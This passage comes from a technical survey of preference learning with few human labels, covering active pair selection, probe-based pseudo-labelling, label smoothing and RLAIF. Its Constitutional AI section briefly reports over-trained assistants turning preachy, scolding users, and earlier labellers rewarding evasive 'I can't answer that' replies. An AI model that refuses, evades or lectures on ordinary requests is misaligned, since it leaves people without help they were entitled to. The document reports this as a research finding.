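The method also needs many more rollouts per label. Each round uses 2,048 rollouts for 64 labels, or 32 per label, while the offline version used about four. Over the whole experiment, the new system used about 640,000 rollouts for 20,000 labels and the offline version used about 800,000 for 200,000, so the new system didn't need more sampling to reach the same quality. But a team with only 400 training labels would need 12,800 rollouts, which would take about 23 hours at Hydra-PPO's measured speed. Collecting random pairs for DPO would need only 800.

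### ActiveUltraFeedback and large quality gaps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that picking the most uncertain pairs can be worse than picking at random. They had 30 open models from 12 families answer each prompt, then used an ensemble to predict the quality of every answer and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They applied different rules to choose one pair of answers per prompt, and used the resulting datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

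The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column shows results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Rule | Pair it picks | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | one answer with a high sampled score, one with a low | 12.7 | 31.2 |
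| DeltaUCB | the largest gap that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | a 32-billion-parameter model's answer over a 0.6-billion one's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the DPO column and below 2 points in the last column as noise. By that standard, InfoMax is clearly worse than random choice for DPO and indistinguishable from it for reward models.

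DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs, hence the claim that one-sixth of the annotations is enough. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

A large gap helps DPO because the label is less likely to be wrong and the contrast between the answers is clearer. But when the predicted gap is large, the ensemble can already guess the label. DeltaQwen goes further by assuming that the larger model always wins, which requires no labels, and it had the best DPO result in the table. Much of the benefit of selection for DPO therefore comes from the text of the answers rather than the labeller's judgement. A reward model, which has to learn what people prefer, gained far less from DeltaQwen's pairs than from random ones.

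The annotations in this study also came from a language model. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average was labeled as preferred. More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that is also judged by a language model.

Using one-sixth of the annotations does not reduce the computing to one-sixth. The pipeline generated 30 answers to every prompt, and for these experiments Melikidze and colleagues had the judge score all of them in advance. A small team could use a few models instead of 30, but it would then have fewer pairs with large score gaps to choose from.

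### Preference variance

Selection can also start with the prompt. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sampled five answers to each prompt, scored them with an existing reward model and computed the predicted preference for every pair. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these predictions from 50%:

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

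A prompt has a high preference variance when its answers differ clearly in predicted quality. Preference variance ranges from 0, when all answers score the same, to 0.25. For example, three letters with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a preference variance of 0.084, while scores of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 give 0.001. Unlike ensemble variance, it doesn't measure the reward model's uncertainty.

Guo and colleagues proved that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance under the current policy. DPO therefore can't learn much from prompts with almost no variance. Because of the cube root, the limits on the gradients for the two sets of letters differ only by a factor of four, even though their variances differ by a factor of 67. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a prompt with high variance may still produce a small gradient. In practice,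 the variance is estimated with a separate reward model and the starting policy, and errors in either loosen the limit further.

In their most striking experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% when trained on all the prompts. After correcting for answer length, the win rates were 34.3% and 32.5%.

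Guo and colleagues describe the labels in this experiment as human annotations, but UltraFeedback's original ratings came from GPT-4 (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *When Data Is the Algorithm*). Djuhera and colleagues compared the recorded preferences in UltraFeedback and three other open datasets with the scores of a separate reward model, which agreed on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Prompts with clearer differences in quality may have fewer mistaken labels, which could explain part of Guo and colleagues' result. Djuhera and colleagues also filtered and combined five datasets into a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on important benchmarks. This filtering happens after labelling, so it reduces computation but not the number of labels needed.

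The comparison between 10% and 100% also doesn't show how well a random 10% would have done. When Guo and colleagues compared the top half of prompts with a random half, using labels from a reward model, the top half's length-corrected win rate was 0.2 to 3.4 points higher across two models and two datasets. These gains are small compared with the headline result and suggest that much of the saving may come from redundancy in the full dataset.

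### What theory guarantees about label counts

Researchers have also proved how many labels active selection needs under simplified conditions. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) try to identify the preferred answer in every pair of a fixed set, with a chosen probability of success. They describe each pair by d numbers, called features, and assume that the true gap in scores is a weighted sum of those features. They also assume that labels follow a known formula such as Bradley-Terry and that no pair is an exact tie.

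Their simpler algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each pair's gap. If an interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5, the exact gap is very uncertain, but the winner is not, because the whole interval lies above zero. If another runs from −0.3 to 0.5, the gap is better known but the winner is still open. The algorithm picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{half the interval's width} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

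This value is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the method selects the second pair for labeling. A rule based on width alone would select the first.

Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than choosing by width. In their example, d pairs share no features, and all have a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. Choosing by width takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

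A second algorithm has a guarantee for any set of pairs that meets the assumptions. For Bradley-Terry labels, the main term in its label count is within a constant factor of a lower bound that applies to every method. That factor is about 1.2 if no true gap exceeds 2, and about 19 if gaps go up to 5. The other terms are too large for the guarantee to be useful in planning a small project. For 400 pairs with ten features and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the warm-up stage alone gives more than 2.5 million labels.

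Zhao and Jun's theory favours near-ties, while Melikidze and colleagues got their best results from pairs with large gaps. The two have different goals. Classifying every pair correctly, as the theory aims to do, requires using labels on the hardest pairs. With a gap of 0.1, about 52.5% of labellers prefer the better answer, and it takes roughly 1,500 labels to establish which answer is better. Knowing this would improve a policy very little. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

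A compromise is to rank several answers to the same prompt through a tournament. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested the Swiss system used in chess, which pairs competitors with similar records, and combined it with an estimate of how informative each match would be. The combination significantly outperformed their other methods when labels were limited.

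Choosing well among sampled answers doesn't help if the policy almost never writes the best one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that in the worst case, online DPO can remain well short of the best policy until it has collected about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

labels. With β at 0.01 this is about 134,000, but with β at 0.05 it is only six, so the warning matters mainly for training with a weak KL penalty. Their remedy, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of answers sampled from the reference model, which pushes the policy towards answers it hasn't tried. They prove that XPO avoids the exponential growth in labels, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences and limits on how hard good answers are to find. Their experiments in support of this were preliminary.

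### Random choice and real annotators

Active selection has fared worse with labels from people. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) hid the labels on 92,858 existing human comparisons of summaries. Their software repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried uncertainty sampling and two selection rules based on an ensemble. None did significantly better than random choice over five training runs.

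They suggest two reasons. Human choices were far noisier on some pairs than on others, so uncertainty sampling tended to pick pairs that people disagreed on. The ensemble should have avoided this, but its members all started from the same pre-trained model and remained too similar. In a follow-up with a simulated labeller, the correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36.

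Their test may understate how much selection can help, because the software could only choose among existing pairs. Asghari and colleagues' system can choose from 120 pairs per prompt, and the fixed random parts of its heads address the problem of similar members. But they have not shown that it works with human labels.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests active selection on simulated control tasks, not language. Its method matched or beat other algorithms on most tasks when labels were computed from the true reward, but with crowd-sourced human labels, none of the active methods beat a version of itself that chose comparisons at random. All the methods learned poorly from the human labels, so noise or disagreement between annotators may have limited how much better selection could help.

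Random choice can work as well as active selection even when a language model provides the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. Its active method chose the prompts on which the policy's output was most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's log-ratios. Across several AI judges, including GPT-5 models, this method had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

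Active selection did help when training was fragile. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a judge trained for safety, random selection lowered scores on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left the scores unchanged. But it did not meaningfully raise win rates, and the more robust models benefited much less.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and it used no separate reward model, so their result doesn't contradict the result from Asghari and colleagues. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are hard to beat because a modern model's own answers already make informative comparisons.

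### Choosing 400 pairs

Labelling 400 comparisons would take people 33 hours at five minutes each, the figure Gleave and Irving use. Sampling sixteen answers for each of 400 prompts takes about 11.5 GPU-hours at Hydra-PPO's speed, so selection is practical even if it saves only part of that labour.

A 100-head ensemble is probably unnecessary at this scale. Asghari and colleagues chose their example pairs with heads that had not yet been trained on any labels, so differences between the heads' predictions could only reflect how differently the backbone represented the two answers. A team can get a similar effect by discarding broken answers and near-duplicates, then picking two answers with very different representations. This is a reasonable inference from how the heads work, but it needs to be tested against random pairs.

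The choice of comparisons should also depend on what the team wants to train. Pairs with a clear difference in quality suit DPO, while a reward model needs more varied pairs, including some whose winner is hard to predict. If several people are available, the team can also choose whom to ask, since annotators differ in expertise and reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers methods that select comparisons and annotators together.

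The 100 comparisons reserved for testing should still be random. Picking difficult comparisons will make the reward model's accuracy look worse than it is on ordinary answers, and picking pairs with large gaps between the answers will make it look better.

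## Spreading a few hundred human labels over a large unlabelled set

DPO learns only from a team's 400 training pairs, however carefully the team chose them. Unlabelled pairs are much easier to get, because a model can write two answers to any prompt. Pseudo-labelling trains a labeller on the human-labelled pairs, known as the seed, then uses it to mark the better answer in thousands of other pairs. The policy trains on these pseudo-labels with DPO or a similar method.

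Pseudo-labels add no human judgement beyond the seed. They help only if the labeller generalises from the seed better than the policy would, or if the extra text is useful in itself. Many will be wrong, so most methods drop uncertain pairs, give them less weight, soften their labels, or use the seed to correct for the labeller's mistakes.

### A linear probe as the labeller

Galatolo and Beloucif use about the simplest labeller possible. When a language model reads a prompt and an answer, each layer produces a list of activations for the last token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

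$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here h is the list of activations from three layers near the middle of the model. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that preferred answers score near 1 and rejected ones near 0. Training the probe on 500 labelled pairs takes under a minute on one GPU.

To label a new pair, the software scores both answers and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. If the polite letter to the professor scores 0.62 and the rude one 0.55, the software marks the polite one as preferred, even though both scores are above 0.5. The probe is 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate when it classifies a single answer as good or bad.

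The table compares a probe with other ways of labelling. The first three rows use the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the classifier in the second row is a LoRA adapter trained on the same 500 pairs.

| Labeller | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model as a judge | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Small model with a trained classifier | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Small model with a linear probe | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
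| 14-billion-parameter model as a judge | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The small judge's verdicts are no better than chance, but its activations contain information about which answer people prefer. Better prompting didn't help, as an automatic prompt optimiser changed the small judge's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, the large judge beats the probe, so a probe is most useful where no competent judge exists.

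The probe probably isn't just picking up labels that the model memorised in pre-training. Llama 2 came out four months before Nectar, and a probe on Llama 2 still reached 78% on Nectar.

Probes trained on 500 pairs scored between 57% and 62% on HH-RLHF across three models. The dataset's annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. If they err independently, a perfect predictor of the majority view would score about 75%. Galatolo and Beloucif argue from the same agreement rate that the probes are already close to the ceiling, but Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, reached 68% to 71% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with reward models trained on all the available labels. The probes therefore miss a good deal that could be learned from more labels.

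### How much 50,000 noisy labels are worth

A rough calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows why labels that are right only 60% of the time can still be useful. At the start of DPO training, swapping a pair's label exactly reverses its update. Out of 100 pairs, 60 push the policy the right way and 40 push it the wrong way, so the net push is that of 20 correct pairs. The signal shrinks to a fifth, but the random variation between pairs stays about the same. Because random variation averages out with the square root of the number of pairs, it takes 25 times as many pairs to make up for the weaker signal. If a labeller has accuracy p and its errors are independent, N pseudo-labels are worth about

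$$N(2p-1)^2$$

clean labels. For 50,000 pairs at 60%, this is 50,000 × 0.2² = 2,000. At 57% it is 980, and at 62% it is 2,880. "Clean" here means as good as the dataset's own labels, including their mistakes, because those labels are the standard against which the accuracy was measured.

Galatolo and Beloucif tested this by training a probe on 500 labels from HH-RLHF, using it to label 50,000 pairs and running DPO on the result. They compared this model with models trained by DPO on 500 to 5,000 of the dataset's own labels. An AI judge, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, compared the models' answers to 500 prompts. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the model trained on the probe's labels.

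| Model | 500 real labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

With 500 comparisons, a difference of less than about eight points could be chance. When both methods had the same 500 labels, the probe gave a clear advantage for two of the five models and made no measurable difference for the others. Real labels overtook it between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for four models, and at or before 1,000 for Gemma. At best, then, 500 labels with the probe were as useful as one or two thousand without it. The calculation above gives a similar range, but it assumes independent errors, so the agreement may be partly luck.

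Some of the improvement doesn't come from the labels. On HH-RLHF, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on probe labels beat the model it started from by 71% to 19%, and the rest were ties. It beat a model trained on the same pairs with random labels by only 48% to 43%. The random-label model must have improved a lot too, presumably because training on the dataset's text helped. Across the five models, probe labels beat random ones by an average of 3 points on HH-RLHF and 13 points on Nectar, where the probe is more accurate. A team that tries pseudo-labelling should include a run with random labels, which needs no extra labels for training, to avoid mistaking the effect of the text for the effect of its seed labels.

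### Errors that do not cancel

Suppose people choose the longer of two letters 60% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to length, and the probe has learned to pick the longer letter every time. Its labels are also 60% accurate, but a policy trained on them learns only to write longer letters, and adding more of these labels would only reinforce this. The formula for 2,000 clean labels fails here because the errors all favour longer letters, so they don't cancel out.

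Real probes make errors of both kinds. On Nectar, the probe's mistakes tended to occur in pairs whose answers differed in length. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, they were concentrated in pairs whose answers were similar in length. Galatolo and Beloucif attribute this to those pairs being the most subjective, but it could also mean that the probe relies on length and does worse when length doesn't distinguish the answers.

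The seed can reveal such errors, because each seed pair can have both a human label and a pseudo-label. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from a known method called prediction-powered inference. In training, it computes the update three times: from the seed with human labels, from the seed with pseudo-labels, and from the large set with pseudo-labels. It then combines them:

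$$g = g_{\text{seed, human}} + \lambda\left(g_{\text{large, pseudo}} - g_{\text{seed, pseudo}}\right)$$

If the labeller favours longer responses, the bias appears in both terms inside the brackets and cancels on average. The policy still follows the human labels, and the large set reduces the noise from having few examples.

However, this correction can only be as precise as the seed allows. Call the labeller's systematic error B, and let S be the part of the variation in human-label updates that pseudo-labels can't predict. With n human labels, the average squared error of the corrected update can't fall below S/n, however many pseudo-labels are available. Using pseudo-labels alone removes this limit but leaves an error of B². Frankel and colleagues combine the two approaches and give the correction a weight of

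$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Suppose S is 1 and n is 400, so S/n is 0.0025. If B is 0.05, then B² is also 0.0025, the best weight on the human labels is one half, and the squared error falls to 0.00125, half of what either approach gives alone. The weight on the human labels rises to 0.94 if B is 0.2 and falls to 0.04 if B is 0.01, in which case the method relies almost entirely on the pseudo-labels.

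In practice B and S are unknown, so the software estimates them from each batch during training. Frankel and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters and report better results than earlier semi-supervised methods, which kept the full correction.

The correction assumes that the labeller performs the same on seed pairs as on new pairs. A probe trained on the same seed will make fewer mistakes on it than on new pairs, so its bias will look smaller than it is. A team could avoid this by training five probes, each on a different four-fifths of the seed, and using each to pseudo-label the remaining fifth. Each probe trains in under a minute, so training all five takes less than five minutes.

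### IPO, DPO and softened labels

The choice of loss also affects how much damage wrong labels do. DPO keeps widening the margin on every pair, including mislabelled ones, while IPO aims for a fixed margin. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels best. They compared models trained on probe labels with models trained on all 50,000 real labels from HH-RLHF. With DPO, the probe-label version of every model lost by at least 27 points. With IPO, the probe-label version won 85% to 14% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 61% to 7% for the smallest Llama model.

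These wins are too large to be good evidence for the method. Labels that match the real ones about 60% of the time shouldn't produce a far better model than the real ones do. More likely, IPO training on the real labels went wrong, and two of the five comparisons did involve models that sometimes produced degenerate text. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO with random labels beat IPO with probe labels in all ten comparisons. Noise in the probe's labels can't explain this on Nectar, where about three-quarters of them are right. Perhaps consistent labels pushed the models too far, while random labels largely cancelled out and left them near their starting point. Theory gives good reasons to expect IPO to resist noise, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

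The human evaluation is also inconclusive. Four people recruited on campus compared 250 pairs of answers from three combinations of model and loss. With DPO, they agreed with the AI judge in preferring the models trained on real labels, by about 40 points. With IPO on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they preferred the probe-trained version by 76% to 19%, whereas the AI judge had preferred the real-label version by 45% to 34%. Galatolo and Beloucif say that people and the judge agreed in direction throughout, but for this IPO comparison that is true only if ties count in the probe's favour. Its sample may also be very small, since the exact percentages would fit 16 wins, one tie and four losses.

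Label smoothing is a simpler way to protect DPO. It treats each label as having a probability ε of being wrong, and mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite one:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label}) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{swapped label})$$

With ε at 0.4, which suits labels that are 60% accurate, the training loss is lowest when the policy's predicted preference is 60%. With β at 0.1, this is a difference of about 4 between the two answers' log-ratios, and widening it further raises the training loss. With this setting, the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 33% of its test comparisons with the model trained on real labels, down from 63%. Its wins rose from 17% to 25%, so most of the avoided defeats became ties.

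### Preferences that alignment may hide

Pseudo-labelling is most attractive when a community's preferences differ from those of existing judges. It may then matter which version of the model the probe is trained on. Alignment moved the average activations of preferred and rejected answers up to 40% further apart on standard datasets, but moved them closer together on PRISM.

The PRISM result suggests training the probe on the pre-trained or supervised fine-tuned version of a model. It is unclear how much accuracy this would preserve, because a larger distance between averages made little difference on the standard datasets, where probes on aligned and pre-trained versions were mostly within 3 points of each other.

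Galatolo and Beloucif also tried the procedure on one group in PRISM, people in Africa aged 18 to 24. They trained a probe on 500 labels from this group, used it to label about 27,000 pairs from the whole dataset, and trained models on those pairs. The comparison models trained directly on all of the group's own labelled pairs. An AI judge might have reflected other people's preferences, so the researchers used a separate model that represents texts as lists of numbers to measure how similar each model's answers were to answers in the group's data. The probe-trained model was closer in six of eight cases according to the paper's table, though its text gives seven. The largest gain was 29%, with IPO, and the two small declines were with DPO.

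Similarity to existing answers reflects style and topic as much as preference, and the probe-trained models were also trained on far more text. Nobody from the group judged the results, so the experiment shows that the procedure can run on such data, but not that the group would prefer the results.

A small seed also gives a few annotators a lot of influence. If 500 labels are spread over 50,000 pairs, each label represents 100 pairs. If the annotators were the easiest people to reach in a community, the policy will learn their preferences as if everyone shared them.

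### Larger seeds and other labellers

Other methods replace the probe with the policy itself, a reward model or a smaller language model. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the policy label its own answers after training on a seed. SSAPO (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*) adds a defence against the worst plausible labelling errors. Huang and colleagues have a reward model label data for its own further training. CW-PO (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*) uses a small language model to label data for a larger one. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) creates new training examples from the seed without writing text.

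None of these methods needs a stronger model as a judge, but their seeds differ greatly in size:

| Method | Seed | What else it needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galatolo and Beloucif | 500 pairs | 50,000 unlabelled pairs | roughly equals DPO on 1,000 to 2,500 labels |
| Kim and colleagues | 2,000 pairs | 58,000 prompts | AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 15.4%, compared with 9.0% for DPO on the seed |
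| Chu and colleagues | 2,000 pairs | 58,000 prompts | AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 24.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | about 11,500 pairs on HH-RLHF | the remaining pairs, unlabelled | reward-model accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 70.5% using all labels |
| Afzali and colleagues | 20% to 30% of a dataset | a model of 125 to 500 million parameters | beats DPO on all the human labels |
| Tao and colleagues | 1,000 pairs | nothing further | better reward models than with generated text |

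The AlpacaEval 2 figures are for 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and include a correction for answer length.

### Policies that label their own answers

Kim and colleagues first train the policy with DPO on the seed set of human labels. The policy then writes two answers to each new prompt. The software compares each answer's probability with its probability under the model before seed training, and labels the answer whose probability has risen more as preferred. DPO's formula for predicting preferences also gives a confidence for each label. The policy trains on these labels, and the process repeats with new prompts, for three rounds in all.

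To limit the effect of wrong labels, Kim and colleagues smooth the 10% of labels with the lowest confidence. They calculate confidence by exaggerating the difference between the current policy and its reference model to approximate a more strongly trained policy. This raised the length-corrected win rate only from 14.4% to 15.4%. Most of the method's overall gain came from the additional self-labelled data.

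Kim and colleagues also tried a seed of about 500 labels. DPO on that seed reached 7.9%, barely above the starting model's 7.6%, and two rounds of self-labelling raised it to 10.4%. With about 6,000 labels, DPO reached 11.4% and self-labelling raised it to 18.5%. Self-labelling added more with the larger seed, so it made human labels more valuable.

SSAPO uses the same seed size and number of rounds. Before each update, it searches for the least favourable version of the pseudo-labelled data, allowing the policy's margins on the pairs to shift by at most ε on average. The policy then trains on that version. Chu and colleagues prove that if the true preferences lie within this limit, the loss from wrong labels grows at most in proportion to ε. The length-corrected win rate was 19.8% with ε at zero, 24.4% at 0.01 and 19.8% at 0.1.

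The 24.4% is the best result from five settings on the benchmark used to report it, so it probably overstates what a team would get. On MT-Bench, which tests a wider range of skills, the Mistral model scored 6.68 out of 10, below the 6.81 for DPO on the seed alone. Uncorrected win rates also depended heavily on answer length. Across three seeds, they ranged from 24% to 33%, with higher rates for seeds that led to longer answers. The corrected rates all fell between 22% and 24%.

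Neither study used human labels, because both seeds came from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. A seed of 2,000 human comparisons would probably be noisier and match AlpacaEval 2's AI judge less closely.

### Using the labeller's confidence

Huang and colleagues discard uncertain pseudo-labels. At first they keep a pair only if the reward model scores one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Later they keep pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, so that the model can also learn from pairs in which both answers are good or both are bad. They retrain the reward model on the pairs they keep, and stop when too few pairs qualify.

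On HH-RLHF, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model from 56.9% to 68.6%. The starting accuracy is suspiciously low, because Galatolo and Beloucif's probe reached 61.5% on a smaller Llama model with 500 labels, and Huang and colleagues' reward model had about 23 times as many labels. The two tests used different parts of the dataset, but their initial reward model was probably undertrained, so some of the gain may come from further training rather than from the pseudo-labels.

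Afzali and colleagues keep every pair but give more weight to those on which the small model is confident. Their method beat DPO trained on all the human labels when it used 30% of them, and also when it used 20%. If they used all of HH-RLHF, 20% is about 34,000 pairs, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work with 400. Confident pairs also tend to have a clearer difference in quality, which helps DPO whoever provides the label, as Melikidze and colleagues found. That could explain how a small model's labels beat the human ones. The advantage shrank as the policy got larger.

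Galatolo and Beloucif got only marginal gains from dropping their probe's uncertain labels. Filtering by confidence helps only if the more confident labels are more often right, and 500 examples may be too few to train a probe whose confidence tracks its accuracy. A team can check this before training by sorting its held-out pairs by the probe's confidence and comparing accuracy in the top and bottom halves, though 100 pairs are enough to detect only a large difference.

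### New examples without new text

Tao and colleagues work with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent finished answers. They train a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct it. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstruction produces the embedding of a slightly different answer, which they give the same label as the original. They then pair the new preferred and rejected embeddings with each other and with the originals, and train a small reward model on all of them.

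The network has half a million parameters and produces examples 18 times as fast as a language model can write them. Tao and colleagues prove that a new pair keeps its original order if the noise and the reconstruction error are small compared with the gap in reward. However, the examples stay close to the 1,000 seed pairs, and a wrong human label is repeated in every copy of that pair. DPO can't use the examples because it needs actual text. The method therefore suits a team that wants a reward model, either to train a policy or to pick the best of several answers, as Tao and colleagues did in their tests.

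### What 400 labels can support

Apart from Kim and colleagues' small-seed test, the only direct evidence on these labellers at close to 400 human labels is for probes. In Galatolo and Beloucif's tests, results improved quickly up to 500 labels and slowly after that. By the formula for independent errors, a probe needs 10,000 pseudo-labelled pairs to equal 400 human labels if it is 60% accurate, but only 1,600 if it is 75% accurate. A team whose probe scores 60% on held-out pairs therefore needs tens of thousands of unlabelled pairs before pseudo-labelling is worth the effort.

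Generating the 100,000 answers for 50,000 pairs would take about a week on one GPU at Hydra-PPO's speed. Downloading pairs from a public dataset saves that week, but other models generated those answers, so they are less relevant to what the team's own policy generates. DPO on the pairs takes up to two more days, judging by the 47 hours it took for the largest model in the probe study. The team can include the human seed in the same training run with a higher weight, since those labels are its most reliable.

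## Replacing human labellers with an AI judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people who label preference pairs with a language model that judges the answers. A labeller trained on 400 comparisons can learn only what those comparisons contain, but a larger language model can compare answers without them because it has already learned from far more text and feedback.

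### From a written principle to a reward

Someone first has to write instructions explaining what makes one answer better than another. These can be as short as a sentence or as long as the full instructions a human rater would get. The software gives the judge these instructions, the prompt and two numbered answers, and ends the input with words such as "Preferred response =". It then reads the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to one.

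Suppose the polite letter to the professor comes first, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.08. That is a 90% preference for the polite letter. The software then swaps the letters and asks again, because the order can affect the verdict. If the preference for the polite letter is now 70%, the final label is the average, 80%.

A reward model can train on this label directly. If p is its predicted probability that the polite letter wins, the penalty is

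$$-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p is 80%, a gap of about 1.4 between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with human labels. A team that uses DPO can skip the reward model and treat the judge's choice as the preferred answer.

The judge can also supply the reward itself. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) calls this direct RLAIF. The judge rates one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 20%, 7 a probability of 50% and 8 a probability of 30%, the score is 7.1, or about 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. This method needs no reward model, which would be trained on answers that the policy soon stops writing, but the judge has to run on every rollout.

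### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced RLAIF in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

In the first stage of training, a model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful content. It criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time according to a randomly chosen principle. A pre-trained model then learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

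The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, and a separate model chose the less harmful one, again using a principle picked at random. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. The model that wrote the first answers had also learned to be helpful from human feedback.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than an older one trained on human labels for harm. But the people who had labelled the older assistant's training data often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", while the crowdworkers who graded the final models were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion. This change of instructions may explain part of the new assistant's lead.

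With too much training, the new assistant became preachy. It could scold users too harshly or tell them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using probabilities as labels instead of plain wins and losses. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

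### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human labels on equal terms, which Constitutional AI had not done. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on labels from the largest one and, separately, on the original human labels for the same answers. People then ranked the trained models' answers. The corrected columns estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

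| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected | Helpful dialogue | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels over supervised model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels over supervised model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The small differences between AI and human labels were not statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harm, people rated as harmless 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the supervised model.

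Direct scoring did at least as well. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, the model trained by direct scoring beat the supervised summariser 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the model trained using a reward model built from the same judge's labels.

This is good evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and ordinary dialogue. A 2026 statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still gives those two tasks as examples. In later experiments with more varied data, AI labels alone added little to an already strong reward model.

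### What an AI label costs

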